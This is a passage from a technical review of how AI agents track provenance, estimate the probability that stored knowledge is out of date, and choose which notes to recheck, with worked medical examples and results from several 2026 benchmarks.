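Hashes would be less reliable for medical text than for code. A hash would flag many purely editorial changes, like NICE's frequent minor updates to its COVID-19 guidelines. It would also have missed the five months when a new trial contradicted the invented hospital's unchanged protocol. A hash can show that a page has changed, but an agent still needs the search date to judge the evidence.

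### Notes derived from a replaced source

When a source changes, the agent also has to find everything it built on that source. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, store links between notes and use them to pass the change along. In the hospital, the old protocol would become "superseded", the note it supports would become "needs verification", and a decision that used the note would become "historical only". The system deletes nothing, so an auditor can still see what the agent believed in February.

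PACMI correctly answered 99% of 300 questions about 100 constructed cases, compared with 90% for the best alternative. The difference came entirely from the 100 questions that contained an outdated assumption, and it depended mostly on a separate step that looks for such assumptions. Without that step, errors on those questions rose from 3 to 50. When PACMI did not pass changes along the links, total errors rose only from 3 to 11, which could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

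Passing changes along may matter more in practice than it did here. Each case had only six old notes, and the model nearly always received the new evidence alongside them, so it could often correct an outdated note by itself. With a store of thousands of notes, it might receive the outdated note alone. The evidence that overwriting old notes does harm is clearer. A system that overwrote them answered 42% of the questions about the past correctly, while PACMI answered all of them correctly.

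Wang and colleagues supplied the links between notes, so their test doesn't show whether an agent can record them reliably. A missing link is hard to notice because the derived note stays "active". The agent should probably record links when it writes the note, while it still has the sources in front of it.

### Changes that nobody announces

A change can invalidate a note even if no one flags the note as affected. If the pharmacy switches from 10 mg tablets to 20 mg tablets, a saved instruction to give two tablets will double the dose, even though the protocol is unchanged and nobody has withdrawn the instruction.

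*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 400 such cases from everyday life. In one, a user says they cycle to work and later mentions a broken leg. The two statements appear in a long history of unrelated conversations. The model then gets three kinds of request: questions about whether the old belief still holds ("does the user still cycle to work?"), requests that assume it does ("since I ride every day, plan my bike maintenance"), and requests that mention neither statement ("suggest a commute for this week").

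The best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall, and the next best got 31.3%. The table splits Gemini's results into cases where the same fact changed, such as a new home city, and cases where a related fact changed, such as the broken leg.

| Request | Same fact changed | Related fact changed |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old belief holds | 92.0% | 69.0% |
| Assumes the old belief | 30.0% | 14.0% |
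| Mentions neither statement | 71.0% | 55.0% |

A model that can identify a belief as outdated when asked directly will often still go along with a request that assumes it. Some of the expected inferences rest on weak evidence, such as concluding from a scorpion in the user's boot and relentless dry heat that the user no longer lives in Portland. That may explain some errors on related facts, but not the drop from 92% to 30% when the same fact changed.

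LightMem was the best of the existing memory systems that Chao and colleagues tested. Even when it had retrieved the new evidence, it failed 78.6% of the time on requests that mentioned neither the old statement nor the new one. It had rarely marked the old notes as needing an update when the new information arrived.

Their prototype, CUPMem, makes that decision when new information arrives. It raised the score of a small model, GPT-4o-mini, from 8.7% to 68.0%, although it still did worse than Gemini on requests that mentioned neither statement. Xiong and colleagues later compared CUPMem with TRACE, which makes the decision when the agent returns to work, on cases where a related fact had changed. CUPMem scored 80.6% and TRACE 58.9%, but CUPMem used four times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process). Deciding early can therefore be worth the extra tokens for notes that an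 agent will use often.

### Rereading the record before acting

A source can also change after an agent plans an action but before it carries it out. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, tested this with eight sources, each feeding three derived documents that recorded their source revision. After planning, Heng reissued one source as a new revision with the same value. Checks that looked only at values, or that relied on a list of changed sources made during planning, let work proceed unsafely in 8 of 8 cases. Checks that reread the provenance just before the final step did so in none of them.

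"Unsafely" here means that three documents cited a superseded revision, not that any number was wrong. An outdated citation can still matter. For example, if a hospital reissues its protocol with the same 20 mg dose but limits it to patients under 75, an agent that compares only the doses will miss the new age limit. The 8 of 8 result doesn't measure how often this happens, because Heng planted the change in an automatic pipeline with no language model.

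Heng also ran a version with AI agents, using simulated customer-service tasks for a phone company. In two of the tasks, a figure changed after the agent had read it but before it acted. When the software checked only the company's rules, the agent acted on the old figure in all 10 runs. Adding a check that compared everything the agent had read with the current values prevented this every time. The agent, which ran on GPT-6 Sol, never reread the figure on its own in these tasks, though it reread changed facts in two others. If an agent places drug orders, the ordering software should therefore check what the agent has read against the current values.

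### Evidence for calling a source outdated

An agent can also wrongly reject guidance that is still current. Kumar and colleagues built SentryLine, which uses ASCO's cancer guidelines to answer questions from doctors and patients. After it drafts an answer, a separate step checks whether the answer relies on old guidance. Any claim that guidance is outdated must quote the replacement passage word for word, and the system discards claims that don't. This prevents a model from declaring a guideline outdated from memory alone.

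The benefit is uncertain. Kumar and colleagues tested SentryLine on 315 questions, some of which set an outdated standard against the current one. Removing the step that checks for old guidance slightly raised the share of fully correct answers to those questions, from 50.9% to 55.6% with DeepSeek-R1 and from 44.4% to 46.3% with Llama 3.3. But on questions from patients, removing it raised DeepSeek-R1's share of incorrect answers from 5.6% to 26.4%. None of these tests measured the effect of the quotation rule alone. SentryLine also misses a replacement if the new guideline doesn't say that it changes earlier advice.

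Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, apply a similar rule to personal assistants. Their system drafts a response and then looks for changes in the user's circumstances that the draft ignores. A change can justify a correction if the system finds quotations for both the old and new states, and the quotation for the new state has the later recorded date. The program takes these dates from the stored entries, so a model can't invent them.

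This method scored 73.6% on the STALE benchmark, compared with 68.6% for the earlier version. A control with the same evidence and number of model calls reached 69.2%, so the extra computing doesn't explain most of the gain. There was no gain on a harder set of cases. The rule confirms that both quotations exist and are in the right order, but a model still has to judge whether the newer statement replaces the older one.

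### Retracted papers

Models are poor at recognising retracted research from memory. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without internet access about 161 high-profile retracted articles. Given the title and abstract, the models answered in 82% to 88% of cases that the article had not been retracted. When they did identify a retraction, they often gave the wrong reasons for it. They made only 28 false claims of retraction across 34,070 sound articles.

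This test shows that a model's failure to flag a paper is almost no evidence that the paper hasn't been retracted. Obscure retractions are probably even harder to recognise, since fewer people have written about them. The test measured only recognition, not how often AI systems cite retracted papers in their answers, which also depends on what their search tools return and whether they look up an article's status.

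The agent should therefore fill in the retraction field from the journal or a register of retractions, and record the date it checked. The field should cover the trials behind a recommendation as well as the guideline, because a protocol can still look valid after a journal retracts a trial it depends on. The agent can then use the "derived from" field to find the affected notes and orders. These need a different label from "historical only", because past decisions that relied on a fabricated trial also need review.

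### Forged dates and withheld updates

All of these methods depend on dates and version labels, which can be missing or wrong. In experiments by Hsu and colleagues, which involved no attacker, one agent used files' last-modified times to work out what had changed. When the researchers gave every file the same recent time, another agent concluded that someone had rewritten everything. Two others treated leftover files from an older version as evidence, which lowered their scores.

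An agent should treat a missing date as unknown, never as recent. It should also record where each date came from, because a date in a publisher's register is more trustworthy than a file's timestamp or a line on an internal wiki. Anyone who can edit that wiki can write "replaces all earlier versions" and add tomorrow's date. SentryLine's quotation rule wouldn't catch this, because the forged sentence is in the text and can be quoted. The agent also has to check that the author had the authority to replace the earlier rule.

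Digital signatures help detect forgery. A publisher signs a document with a secret key, and anyone can confirm that the text is the publisher's and that nobody has altered it. But the hospital's January 2024 protocol would still have a valid signature in June 2026. An attacker who controls the server, or a broken copying process, could keep sending the agent this genuine old version instead of the new one.

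Software distributors face the same problem, because an attacker may want a computer to keep running an old program with a known security hole. The Update Framework, an open standard for software updates, therefore signs a description of what is current as well as the files themselves. One signed list identifies the approved files by their hashes. A second gives the current version number of the first, and a short signed "timestamp" file points to the newest set. All three have expiry dates, and the timestamp file usually expires very soon after it is signed.

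A computer that follows the standard rejects a list with a lower version number than one it has already accepted, so an attacker can't return it to an older list. It also rejects an expired timestamp, so an attacker can hide a new release only until the last genuine timestamp expires. If the invented hospital had signed a statement on March 1 that was valid for one day, an attacker could have hidden the new dose until March 2. If the statement had been valid for 30 days, the attacker could have hidden it until the end of the month.

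To offer this protection, a guideline publisher would need to keep a machine-readable list of its recommendations, with the current version of each and what it replaced. It would have to re-sign the list on schedule, even when nothing had changed, and protect its keys and replace them if someone stole them. Agents would need a reliable clock and a trustworthy first copy of the publisher's public keys. A hospital could do this for its own protocols more easily than hundreds of medical societies could agree on a common format.

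A recent signature would show only that the publisher had issued nothing newer. A program can renew the signature every night while nobody searches for new trials, much as Cochrane's COVID-19 reviews kept the label "living" after their updates had stopped. The signed statement should therefore include the date of the evidence search behind each recommendation.

Expiry also causes a problem if the publisher's signing system breaks down or its funding ends. Every recommendation on the list then expires at once, and the agent can't tell this failure from an attack. It should treat the recommendations as unchecked, and the hospital needs another way to confirm a dose that a patient is waiting for.

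## How can an agent estimate the chance that a source no longer holds?

When a hospital's register is offline or a publisher's signed list has expired, an agent can't look up whether a rule is still current. But it can estimate how likely the rule is to be out of date from how long similar sources have lasted and any later checks. This estimate is the staleness probability, q. If q is 0.22, about 22 of every 100 sources in the same position should be out of date.

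### A base rate and a starting date

*How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* supplies a first estimate for medical reviews. Half of its reviews had a signal that they needed updating by 5.5 years after publication. With a constant hazard, that means a rate of ln 2 / 5.5, or 0.126 per year, and the chance that a review of age t is out of date is

q(t) = 1 − exp(−0.126t).

The formula gives 12% at one year and 22% at two, while the study observed 15% and 23%. Part of the one-year gap arises because 7% of the reviews already had a signal on the day they came out, while the formula assumes none did. Starting the curve at 93% valid and keeping the same median gives 17% at one year and 26% at two, which is slightly too high. With only 100 reviews, errors of this size aren't worth correcting. The confidence interval for the median, 4.6 to 7.6 years, by itself puts q at two years between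 17% and 26%.

The 7% does matter for very recent sources. An agent that reads a review published yesterday should start with a q of about 7%, not zero.

The agent also has to count age from publication, as the study did. For a review whose literature search ended two years ago, putting t = 2 into the formula gives 22%, but only 11% of the reviews had a signal within two years of their search. Subtracting the median delay of 1.4 years between search and publication gives an age of 0.6 years. The curve that starts at 93% then gives about 13%, close to the observed 11%.

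### Adjusting for the field and the claim

Cardiovascular reviews had a hazard ratio of 2.70 compared with all the other reviews. The average rate of 0.126 already includes the cardiovascular reviews, so multiplying it by 2.70, to get a q of 49% at two years, would count them twice.

To correct this, the agent needs to know what share of the reviews were cardiovascular. If it was a fifth (an invented figure), the rates that keep the ratio at 2.70 and the overall median at 5.5 years are 0.276 per year for cardiovascular reviews and 0.102 for the rest. At two years, q is 42% for a cardiovascular review and 18% for any other. The ratio is uncertain, and across its confidence interval the cardiovascular figure would range from under 30% to over 60%.

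The rate should also count only changes that would alter what the agent does. Many signals for updating concern the certainty of the evidence and would not change the dose. If one signal in three would change an order, the rate for that purpose is 0.042 per year, and q at two years falls to 8%. One in three is a guess, which a hospital could replace with a count from its own past revisions.

For many facts, nobody has measured how often facts of the same kind change. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023) tries to predict from a fact's wording how long it will stay true. For example, "The last Summer Olympic Games were held in Athens" stays true for four years. An agent could use such a prediction to set a rough starting rate until better data exist.

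### When the rate changes with age

In the Spanish study of 113 guideline recommendations, the share of still-valid recommendations that went out of date each year seemed to fall with age, from 8.0% to 6.8%, 5.1% and then 4.3%. The decline could be chance. It could also occur without any recommendation becoming more durable, because the less durable ones may go out of date first and leave the more durable ones behind.

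Suppose a third of the recommendations are fragile and lose 24% of their remaining number each year, while the other two thirds never change. The share still valid after t years is

S(t) = 2/3 + 1/3 × 0.76ᵗ,

which gives 92.0%, 85.9%, 81.3% and 77.8% for the first four years. These match the study's figures except at two years, where it found 85.7%. The fragile recommendations drop out first, so the survivors are increasingly the durable ones. After four years, only 14% of the survivors are fragile, and the group's yearly loss falls to about 3%.

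This fit is almost perfect, but a formula with two adjustable numbers will often fit four points, and other formulas fit nearly as well. The formulas give different predictions for later years. At ten years, a constant rate that matches the four-year figure leaves 53% of recommendations valid, a Weibull curve (which lets the hazard rise or fall steadily with age) leaves about 59%, and the mixture leaves 69%. An agent therefore shouldn't extrapolate a curve far beyond the ages the study covered.

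The hazard can also rise with age. Whole guidelines went out of date slowly at first and then faster, so an agent can't apply the pattern for single recommendations to the guidelines that contain them.

### What a clean search is worth

Suppose q is 0.22 for a two-year-old review, and the agent then searches for newer trials, guidelines and safety alerts. Suppose also that the search would catch 80% of the changes that matter and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 such reviews, 22 are out of date, and the search flags 17.6 of them on average. It misses the other 4.4, which sit among 82.4 reviews with a clean result. If the search finds nothing, q is therefore 4.4 / 82.4, or about 5%. In general, for a search that catches a share s of changes,

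new q = q(1 − s) / (q(1 − s) + 1 − q).

Real searches raise false alarms. If this search also flagged 10% of the reviews that still held, a clean result would leave q at about 6%, almost the same as without false alarms. A flag would be much weaker evidence that a review was out of date, because only 69% of the flagged reviews would be. In RAND's test of its own surveillance method, just over half of the flagged conclusions had changed substantially.

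Repeating the search the next day should leave q at 5%, because it will probably miss the same changes. A different method that also caught 80% of changes, and whose misses were unrelated to those of the first, would lower q to about 1%. After any check, q starts to rise again. At 0.126 per year, a review's q would rise from 5% to about 17% in a year.

The value of s also depends on the kind of change. A hospital's register records nearly every replacement of a protocol but no new trials. An agent should therefore estimate the chance that someone has replaced a rule separately from the chance that the evidence behind it has changed. The agent's developers can measure s for each kind of check by running the check on known changes.

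### Plans that rest on several sources

An order may depend on more than one source. Suppose a renewal uses a dosing rule with a q of 0.22, a table of drug interactions with a q of 0.10 and a note on tablet strength with a q of 0.05. If the three go out of date independently, the chance that at least one no longer holds is

1 − (1 − 0.22)(1 − 0.10)(1 − 0.05) = 0.33.

If the sources are not independent, the chance that at least one is out of date lies between the largest single q and the sum of all three, or between 22% and 37%. The lower limit applies if the table and the note are only ever out of date when the dosing rule is too. The upper limit applies if no two of the three are ever out of date together. Sources that rest on the same review tend to go out of date together, so their combined q is nearer the lower limit. Here the limits are close enough that the agent can often ignore how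 the sources are related. With 20 sources at 5% each, the limits are 5% and 100%, and the agent needs its provenance records to see which sources share an origin.

### How other kinds of knowledge change

Outside medicine, rates of change differ by orders of magnitude, and so does the ease of finding out that a change has happened.

| Source | Pace of change | Where a change becomes visible |
|---|---|---|
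| Systematic review | Half have a signal for updating by 5.5 years | In new studies that somebody has to find |
| US Supreme Court precedent | No usable rate | In a later opinion that overrules it |
| Registry entry for an agent's tool | About 12% change within 30 days | In the registry |
| The tool's interface | Unknown from registry data | On the tool's own server |
| Web page | Half changed or were replaced within 50 days in 1999 | On the page itself |

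The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for AI agents to find and call tools that other people run, and its official public registry lists the servers that offer these tools. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) compared 120 snapshots of the registry over 89 days, as it grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers. On a typical day, 1.47% of the entries changed. If that rate compounded, about 36% of entries (1 − 0.9853³⁰) would change at least once within 30 days, but the measured figure was 11.9%. Over 89 days, the predicted figure was 73% and the measured figure was 19%.

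The prediction is wrong because it assumes that each change happens to a different server. Three quarters of the servers never changed their entries, and the busiest 5% made 61% of all changes. An agent that uses the number of changes per day to estimate the share of entries that are out of date will therefore badly overestimate q for most entries and underestimate it for a few.

New entries also changed more often than older ones. Among 5,594 servers that Bharti could follow from their first week to their tenth, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days to 6.9. The servers themselves seem to have become more stable with age. A mixture of fragile and durable servers can't explain the fall, because servers that changed often stayed in the count after each change.

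Bharti at first used the registry's "published" field as a server's starting date. The field resets with every new version, so this analysis gave a plausible but completely wrong result.

In the data, a scanner had judged the descriptions of 18,543 servers, and 747 of its verdicts concerned text that was no longer in the registry. About half of those verdicts (379) were already out of date when the scanner made them, because it had read an old copy, much like the 7% of reviews that were out of date on publication. Only 13 of the 747 had passed their scheduled expiry date, so relying on expiry dates would have missed nearly all of them. *ERRAND* (2026), a method for maintaining agents' memories, ties its rechecks to changes in the world instead of the calendar.

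An unchanged registry entry is weak evidence that the tool is unchanged. The entry's description is at most 100 characters long, and a server can change what its tools do without changing the description. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined 72,606 version records for 21,643 servers and found no tool definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them. An agent has to query the tool's server to find out whether the tool still takes the same inputs.

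### Overruled precedents

Courts announce when they overrule a decision, but they do so in long opinions, where a model can miss it. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, collected 236 pairs of cases in which the US Supreme Court explicitly overruled an earlier decision. They gave five models the full text of each later opinion, typically about 17,600 words, and asked which case it had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, identified all the overruled cases in 73% of the pairs, and GPT-5 did so in 71%.

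GPT-5 found 82% of the pairs in opinions since 1954 but only 35% in opinions from before 1882, though the oldest group had only 17 pairs. Models sometimes named only one of several overruled cases, or named a case that the opinion merely mentioned. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. An agent that uses one of these models to check a precedent should set s no higher than the model's measured success rate, and lower if the agent might not find the right opinion to read.

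These data can't provide a base rate because they include only decisions that the Court overruled. To estimate the chance that a precedent will be overruled in a given year, an agent would also need the number of precedents still standing each year. The list also leaves out decisions that the Court narrowed or undermined without overruling them, some of which a lawyer would consider unsafe to rely on.

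### Web pages

Search engines have faced the same problem since the 1990s, because they keep copies of pages that other people edit. Cho (2001), in *Crawling the Web*, downloaded about 720,000 pages from 270 popular sites every day for four months in 1999. More than 40% of commercial pages changed every day, while more than half of the pages on university and government sites did not change at all. A constant rate of change described individual pages well. Among pages that changed every 10 days on average, the gaps between changes followed the exponential pattern that a constant rate predicts.

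Estimating a page's rate is harder than it looks, because a daily visit can detect at most one change per day. Suppose a program visits a page on 10 days and finds it changed 6 times. The obvious estimate is 0.6 changes a day, but this misses any day with two or more changes. Cho works from the visits without a change instead. If the page changes at rate λ, the chance of no change in a day is exp(−λ), so the 4 unchanged visits out of 10 suggest that λ is −ln(4/10), or 0.92. This simple version fails if the page changed every time, because the logarithm of zero is infinite, so Cho adds a half to both counts:

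λ = −ln((4 + 0.5) / (10 + 0.5)) = 0.85 per day.

Dividing the number of detected changes by the time elapsed underestimates how often a source changes, because each visit can detect at most one change. More visits at the same interval do not reduce the error. If a page changes once a week on average and a program visits every two weeks, the estimate is on average 57% too low. The same problem affects an agent that checks a guideline every three years and counts at most one revision each time.

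A constant rate that suits one page may not suit a group of pages. *Look back, look around* (2021) reports that an estimator based on the Weibull curve had smaller errors than constant-rate methods on 27,000 frequently visited pages.

*Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon, 2026) uses these ideas to decide when a system can reuse an earlier answer instead of searching again. Its system, FreshCache, sorts questions into classes and gives each a half-life, from 30 seconds for traffic and weather to 22 days for "timeless" facts such as history and definitions. It reuses a saved answer only if the estimated chance that the pages it came from have changed is at most 10%.

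The half-life for timeless facts is only 22 days because it measures changes to pages, and a page about a medieval battle can change without the battle's date changing. A language model judged that only 34.3% of 396 detected changes would make a saved answer wrong. That share may be too high, since only 17.2% of the changes led to an error in a separate test of complete answers.

FreshCache also concluded that a single constant rate can't describe both quick and slow changes. When Mansoor and colleagues fitted the half-lives to changes within one hour and tested them at 24 hours, 3.3% of the reused answers were based on pages that had changed, compared with 1.4% when they fitted and tested on the same data. Asking the server whether a page has changed would avoid the need to estimate, but only 11.3% of the servers in their test answered that a page was unchanged.

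### How far timestamps can go

An agent's own notes usually show when it saved them, so the simplest approach is to trust the newest. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this on Wikidata facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete played for. It stored the versions of 468 facts in order, then had the system retrieve the current version of each. An ordinary search ranked the current version first 46.4% of the time. Taking the two best matches and choosing the one with the later timestamp gave the current version 92.5% of the time.

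Most of the facts had only two versions, so the two best matches usually included both, which raised the average. For the 45 facts with three or more versions, the method found the current one only 53.3% of the time, because the newest version was often not among the two best matches. An agent most needs help with these facts because they change the most.

The method also depends on correct timestamps. When Murshed shuffled them, accuracy fell to 48.4%, about the same as with no timestamps. A store that overwrites an old fact whenever a new statement arrives doesn't need timestamps, and it reached 97.2% when statements arrived in order. But when an old report arrived late for half of the facts, its accuracy fell to 48.6%, because it replaced correct facts with outdated ones and kept no record of the conflict.

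Dates also help the model that reads the results. When Qwen2.5-14B received the five best matches, with the newer of the top two first, it answered 32.9% of the questions correctly without dates and 95.7% with the year beside each statement. Ahmed and colleagues found that dates alone rarely stopped a model from relying on an old document. The results probably differ because their models received only the old document, while Qwen2.5-14B could compare the old statement with the new one.

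In Murshed's test, the newest statement in the store was always the correct answer, so the results show how well timestamps can pick the latest of several stored versions, but not whether that version still holds, which is what q estimates. If an agent's only note on a dose dates from January 2024, that note will always be its newest, even if the recommended dose has since changed.

### Does an average say anything about one document?

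A reasonable objection is that a rate for 100 other reviews doesn't show whether the document in front of the agent still holds. The data partly support this, since no feature of the original reviews reliably predicted which ones would need updating within two years. A document also belongs to several groups with different rates. A two-year-old cardiovascular review had a q of 23% when grouped with all reviews and 42% when grouped only with cardiovascular reviews.

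The objection is a good reason for the agent to check the document's actual status whenever it can. When it can't, it has to act on some estimate, and treating every unchecked source as current amounts to setting q at zero. In 1,000 decisions that each rely on a different two-year-old review, that assumption would be wrong more than 200 times.

An item's own history can also narrow the estimate. Bharti split the 89 days in half and found that 31.2% of the servers that changed their entries in the first half changed them again in the second, compared with 4.4% of the others. A short history is less useful, however. If an agent has visited a page three times and never seen it change, Cho's formula gives a rate of exactly zero, which is too confident.

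A standard remedy is to blend the item's history with the group's rate. For a group that changes about once in eight years, the agent can act as if it had already watched each item for eight years and seen one change:

rate = (1 + changes seen) / (8 + years watched).

An item with no changes in three years then gets a rate of 0.09 changes per year, and one with two changes in that time gets 0.27. The eight years determine how much the group's rate affects the item's estimate. If a group's members differ as widely as those in the tool registry, the agent should reduce the number of years and the number of changes by the same factor, for example to a quarter of a change in two years, so that an item's own record counts sooner.

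### Checking the estimates

An agent's estimates are calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the sources it gives a q of about 20% turn out to be out of date. To test this, the agent has to save each q when it relies on a source. Someone then checks a random sample of those sources, groups them by q, and compares each group's average q with the share that had gone out of date.

The sample has to include sources with a low q. If the agent's developers check only the sources it suspects, they will never find the ones it wrongly trusted. Low values of q also take many checks to verify. If the true rate is 5%, a sample of 100 sources will usually contain between 1 and 10 outdated ones, which overlaps heavily with what a true rate of 10% would produce. About 400 checks would distinguish the two rates fairly well.

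The developers also need to decide in advance what counts as out of date, since experts often disagree about whether new evidence matters. "Would today's source have led to a different order?" is easier to answer consistently than "Does this guideline need an update?" Developers can get results sooner by testing the agent on older sources. For instance, they can give it only what was available in 2022, ask for its estimates, and compare them with later editions. However, the model may have been trained on some of those editions, which could make its estimates look better than they are.

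A common overall measure is the Brier score, the average of (q − outcome)², where q is the estimated chance that the source is out of date, and the outcome is 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. Lower is better, but the score means little without a comparison. FreshCache's learned model scored 0.098, and 10.9% of the examples in its data had changed. If the test data had a similar share, giving every example a q of 10.9% would score 0.109 × 0.891, or 0.097, so the learned model did no better than a constant guess by this measure.

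The model's average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 0.14, larger than the share of pages that had changed. This is probably because its training weighted each changed example about eight times as heavily as an unchanged one, which pushes the estimates up. Using the model to choose which answers to reuse still cut the share resting on changed pages from 3.3% to 0.1%. But on two outside sets of questions, far fewer answers qualified for reuse, and Mansoor and colleagues recommend the simple half-lives there. A model can rank sources well by risk even when its probabilities are wrong, but an agent needs accurate probabilities to combine them across a plan or weigh them against possible harm.

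An agent's estimates can also be well calibrated overall but wrong within groups. An agent that gave every two-year-old review a q of 23% would be well calibrated on the mix of reviews in the earlier example, but far too confident in the cardiovascular reviews and too doubtful of the rest. Developers should therefore compare estimates with outcomes separately for each field, and for the kinds of source whose errors could do the most harm.

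## What should an agent recheck when it cannot recheck everything?

An agent may hold thousands of notes and have time to check only a handful before it acts. A check is useful only if its result could change what the agent does, and that depends on the stakes as well as on how doubtful the note is. Checking the most doubtful notes first is therefore often a poor use of the agent's time.

### What one check is worth

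Suppose an agent is deciding whether to act on a stored rule. Acting brings a gain g if the rule still holds and a loss L if it does not, and not acting counts as zero. Without a check, acting is worth (1 − q)g − qL on average, so the agent should act only if that figure is positive. A perfect check lets it act when the rule holds and hold back when it doesn't, which is worth (1 − q)g. The value of the check is the improvement over the agent's best choice without it:

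value = the smaller of qL and (1 − q)g.

If the agent would have acted without the check, the check prevents the loss L with probability q. If it would not have acted, the check lets it obtain the gain g with probability 1 − q.

Suppose a retrieved rule has a probability q = 0.22 of being out of date, and acting on it gains 2 if it is current and loses 10 if it is not. Acting unchecked has an expected value of 0.78 × 2 − 0.22 × 10 = −0.64, so the agent should not do it. A perfect check is worth 0.78 × 2 = 1.56, because the agent would then act only if the rule is current. The check is worth making if the effort it takes is equivalent to 0.5 in the same units. If the effort is equivalent to 2, the agent should neither check the rule nor act on it.

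A check is worth less the surer the agent is that the rule holds or that it doesn't. When q is 1%, the rule almost certainly holds and the check is worth only 0.1. It is worth the same when q is 95% and the rule almost certainly doesn't hold. The value peaks at q = g/(g + L), here 17%, where it reaches 1.67. If making the check takes 0.5 off that value, it is worthwhile only when q is between 5% and 75%.

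The formula assumes that a check shows only whether the rule still holds. A hospital register also gives the new rule, so the agent can act correctly whether or not the old one holds. This makes looking up a rule with a q of 0.95 worth 2 instead of 0.1. An agent that is nearly sure a rule is out of date should look for its replacement rather than test the old one.

### The same note can need different checks

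*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer's address that an agent saved 60 days ago. The agent can reasonably use the address unchecked to send some printed documents, but should confirm it before sending something valuable. The saved address has the same age, source and q in both cases, so any score based on it alone would also be the same.

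The program AMV-Guard lists the facts that a proposed action depends on, estimates the chance that each is wrong, and chooses which to check by how valuable the result would be. In tests where only the size of the possible loss varied, it checked none of the low-loss cases, 16% of the medium-loss cases and 63% of the high-loss cases.

Real checks miss some changes, and a check that misses too many can be useless when the possible loss is largest. Suppose a search costs 0.5, catches 80% of changes and never raises a false alarm, with q still at 0.22 and g at 2. If L is below about 2.8, the agent should act without searching, because the search costs more than it saves. If L is between 2.8 and about 24, it should search first. Above 24, it should neither search nor act, because a clean result would still leave a 5% chance of a very large loss, and the search isn't worth its cost. Wang and colleagues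 prove that the same pattern can arise for a check that errs equally often in both directions. A perfect check has no such upper limit, and in this example it stays worth 1.56 however large the loss.

Two checks can be valuable together even if neither is useful alone. Suppose an order depends on a dose and a tablet strength, each with an independent q of 0.22, and a mistake in either means a loss of 10. If the agent checks only the dose, the tablet strength is still too doubtful for it to act, so the check doesn't change its decision. Checking both lets the agent act 61% of the time, which is worth 1.22 before subtracting anything for the checks themselves. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, letting AMV-Guard look two checks ahead raised the share of safe actions it carried out from 17% to 100%, without allowing any harmful ones.

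The main test of AMV-Guard used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment with tools for tasks such as sending messages. AMV-Guard carried out every safe action and no harmful one that it had the facts to judge, and it spent 34% less on checks than a non-adaptive version with the same information. In another environment, AppWorld, a simpler version spent 21% less but completed slightly fewer tasks (28.0% against 30.5%). There, 7.9% of cases still ended in a harmful action, so the savings seem to carry over better than the protection against harmful actions.

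### Pricing checks across a whole store

An agent should check a note it uses every day more than one it uses once a year, because a single check benefits every later use. *ERRAND* applies this in a method for agents with a limited number of actions, where every action used for checking leaves one fewer for the agent's tasks.

The method first lets confidence in each fact fade when the agent has no news of it. If facts go out of date at a rate λ and change back at a rate μ, the chance that a fact no longer holds after time t is

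q(t) = q∞ + (q₀ − q∞) exp(−(λ + μ)t), with q∞ = λ/(λ + μ),

where q₀ is the chance at the start. In one group of facts, λ was 0.006 per step and μ was 0.020, so q levels off at 23% however long the agent goes without looking. The formula for medical reviews lets q climb towards 100% because it assumes that an outdated review never becomes right again. That is usually reasonable in medicine, but shops reopen and prices return to old levels. When the researchers removed the possibility of change in both directions from the method, its success rate fell by 5.0 percentage points.

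When a task takes the agent past a place it has notes about, it also compares the notes with what it finds there, so it doesn't need a separate check. This largely keeps frequently used knowledge up to date, and the agent can use its dedicated checks for notes that ordinary work doesn't reach.

For those notes, the method multiplies the value of one check by how often the agent uses the note and how long the answer should stay useful, then divides by the number of actions the check takes. The agent makes the check only if the result exceeds a threshold. This threshold rises while the agent is using up its allowance of actions and falls while it has actions to spare, but never below a set minimum. The agent can therefore leave part of its allowance unused if no remaining check is worth an action.

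When a note becomes too doubtful, the agent suspends it instead of deleting it. The agent stops acting on the note but still compares it with whatever it happens to observe, so it can restore the note without a separate check. If the fact has changed, the agent records the new value and keeps the old one as an earlier version. Ignoring observations of suspended notes lowered the score by 3.1 points.

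### What the pricing achieved

The researchers tested the method in a scripted world of sites, paths and prices, where facts changed without announcement. An agent running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, started with 26 correct notes and worked through 2,000 steps. When it never rechecked its notes, it succeeded on 85.8% of the steps that relied on a note that was still true and 6.3% of the steps that relied on an outdated one.

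The table compares ways of using an allowance of 12 checking actions per 100 steps. "Success" covers all the steps that the notes could affect.

| Policy | Steps spent on checks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 51.1% |
| Hide every outdated note, using perfect knowledge | 0% | 53.8% |
| Check notes at random | 10.6% | 60.8% |
| Check notes on a fixed rota | 10.8% | 61.4% |
| Check the most doubtful note whenever the budget allows | 12.1% | 61.9% |
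| ERRAND | 10.9% | 71.9% |

Eager checking, which checks the most doubtful note first, did barely better than checking at random. ERRAND scored ten points higher than eager checking on the same budget. With no limit, eager checking took up 70.7% of all steps and still reached only 67.4%, while ERRAND stopped on its own at 11.0% of steps. Hiding outdated notes helped little, even when every outdated note was known, because the agent still lacked the correct information.

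A check can come too early to help, as in one example the researchers chose from the logs. A required fuse changed from short to long at step 641. The eager agent had confirmed at step 503 that the fuse was short and never checked again, so its delivery failed at step 720. The ERRAND agent never made a separate check of the fuse, but at step 690 it visited the same site to check something else, noticed the new requirement, and succeeded at step 722.

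Judging which checks are worthwhile depends on good estimates of q. When the researchers made the method treat confirmations and contradictions alike, its success rate fell by 13.0 points to 58.3%, lower than random checking achieved in the main comparison. This was the largest drop from any single change. An agent with badly calibrated estimates may do better by rechecking items in a fixed rotation.

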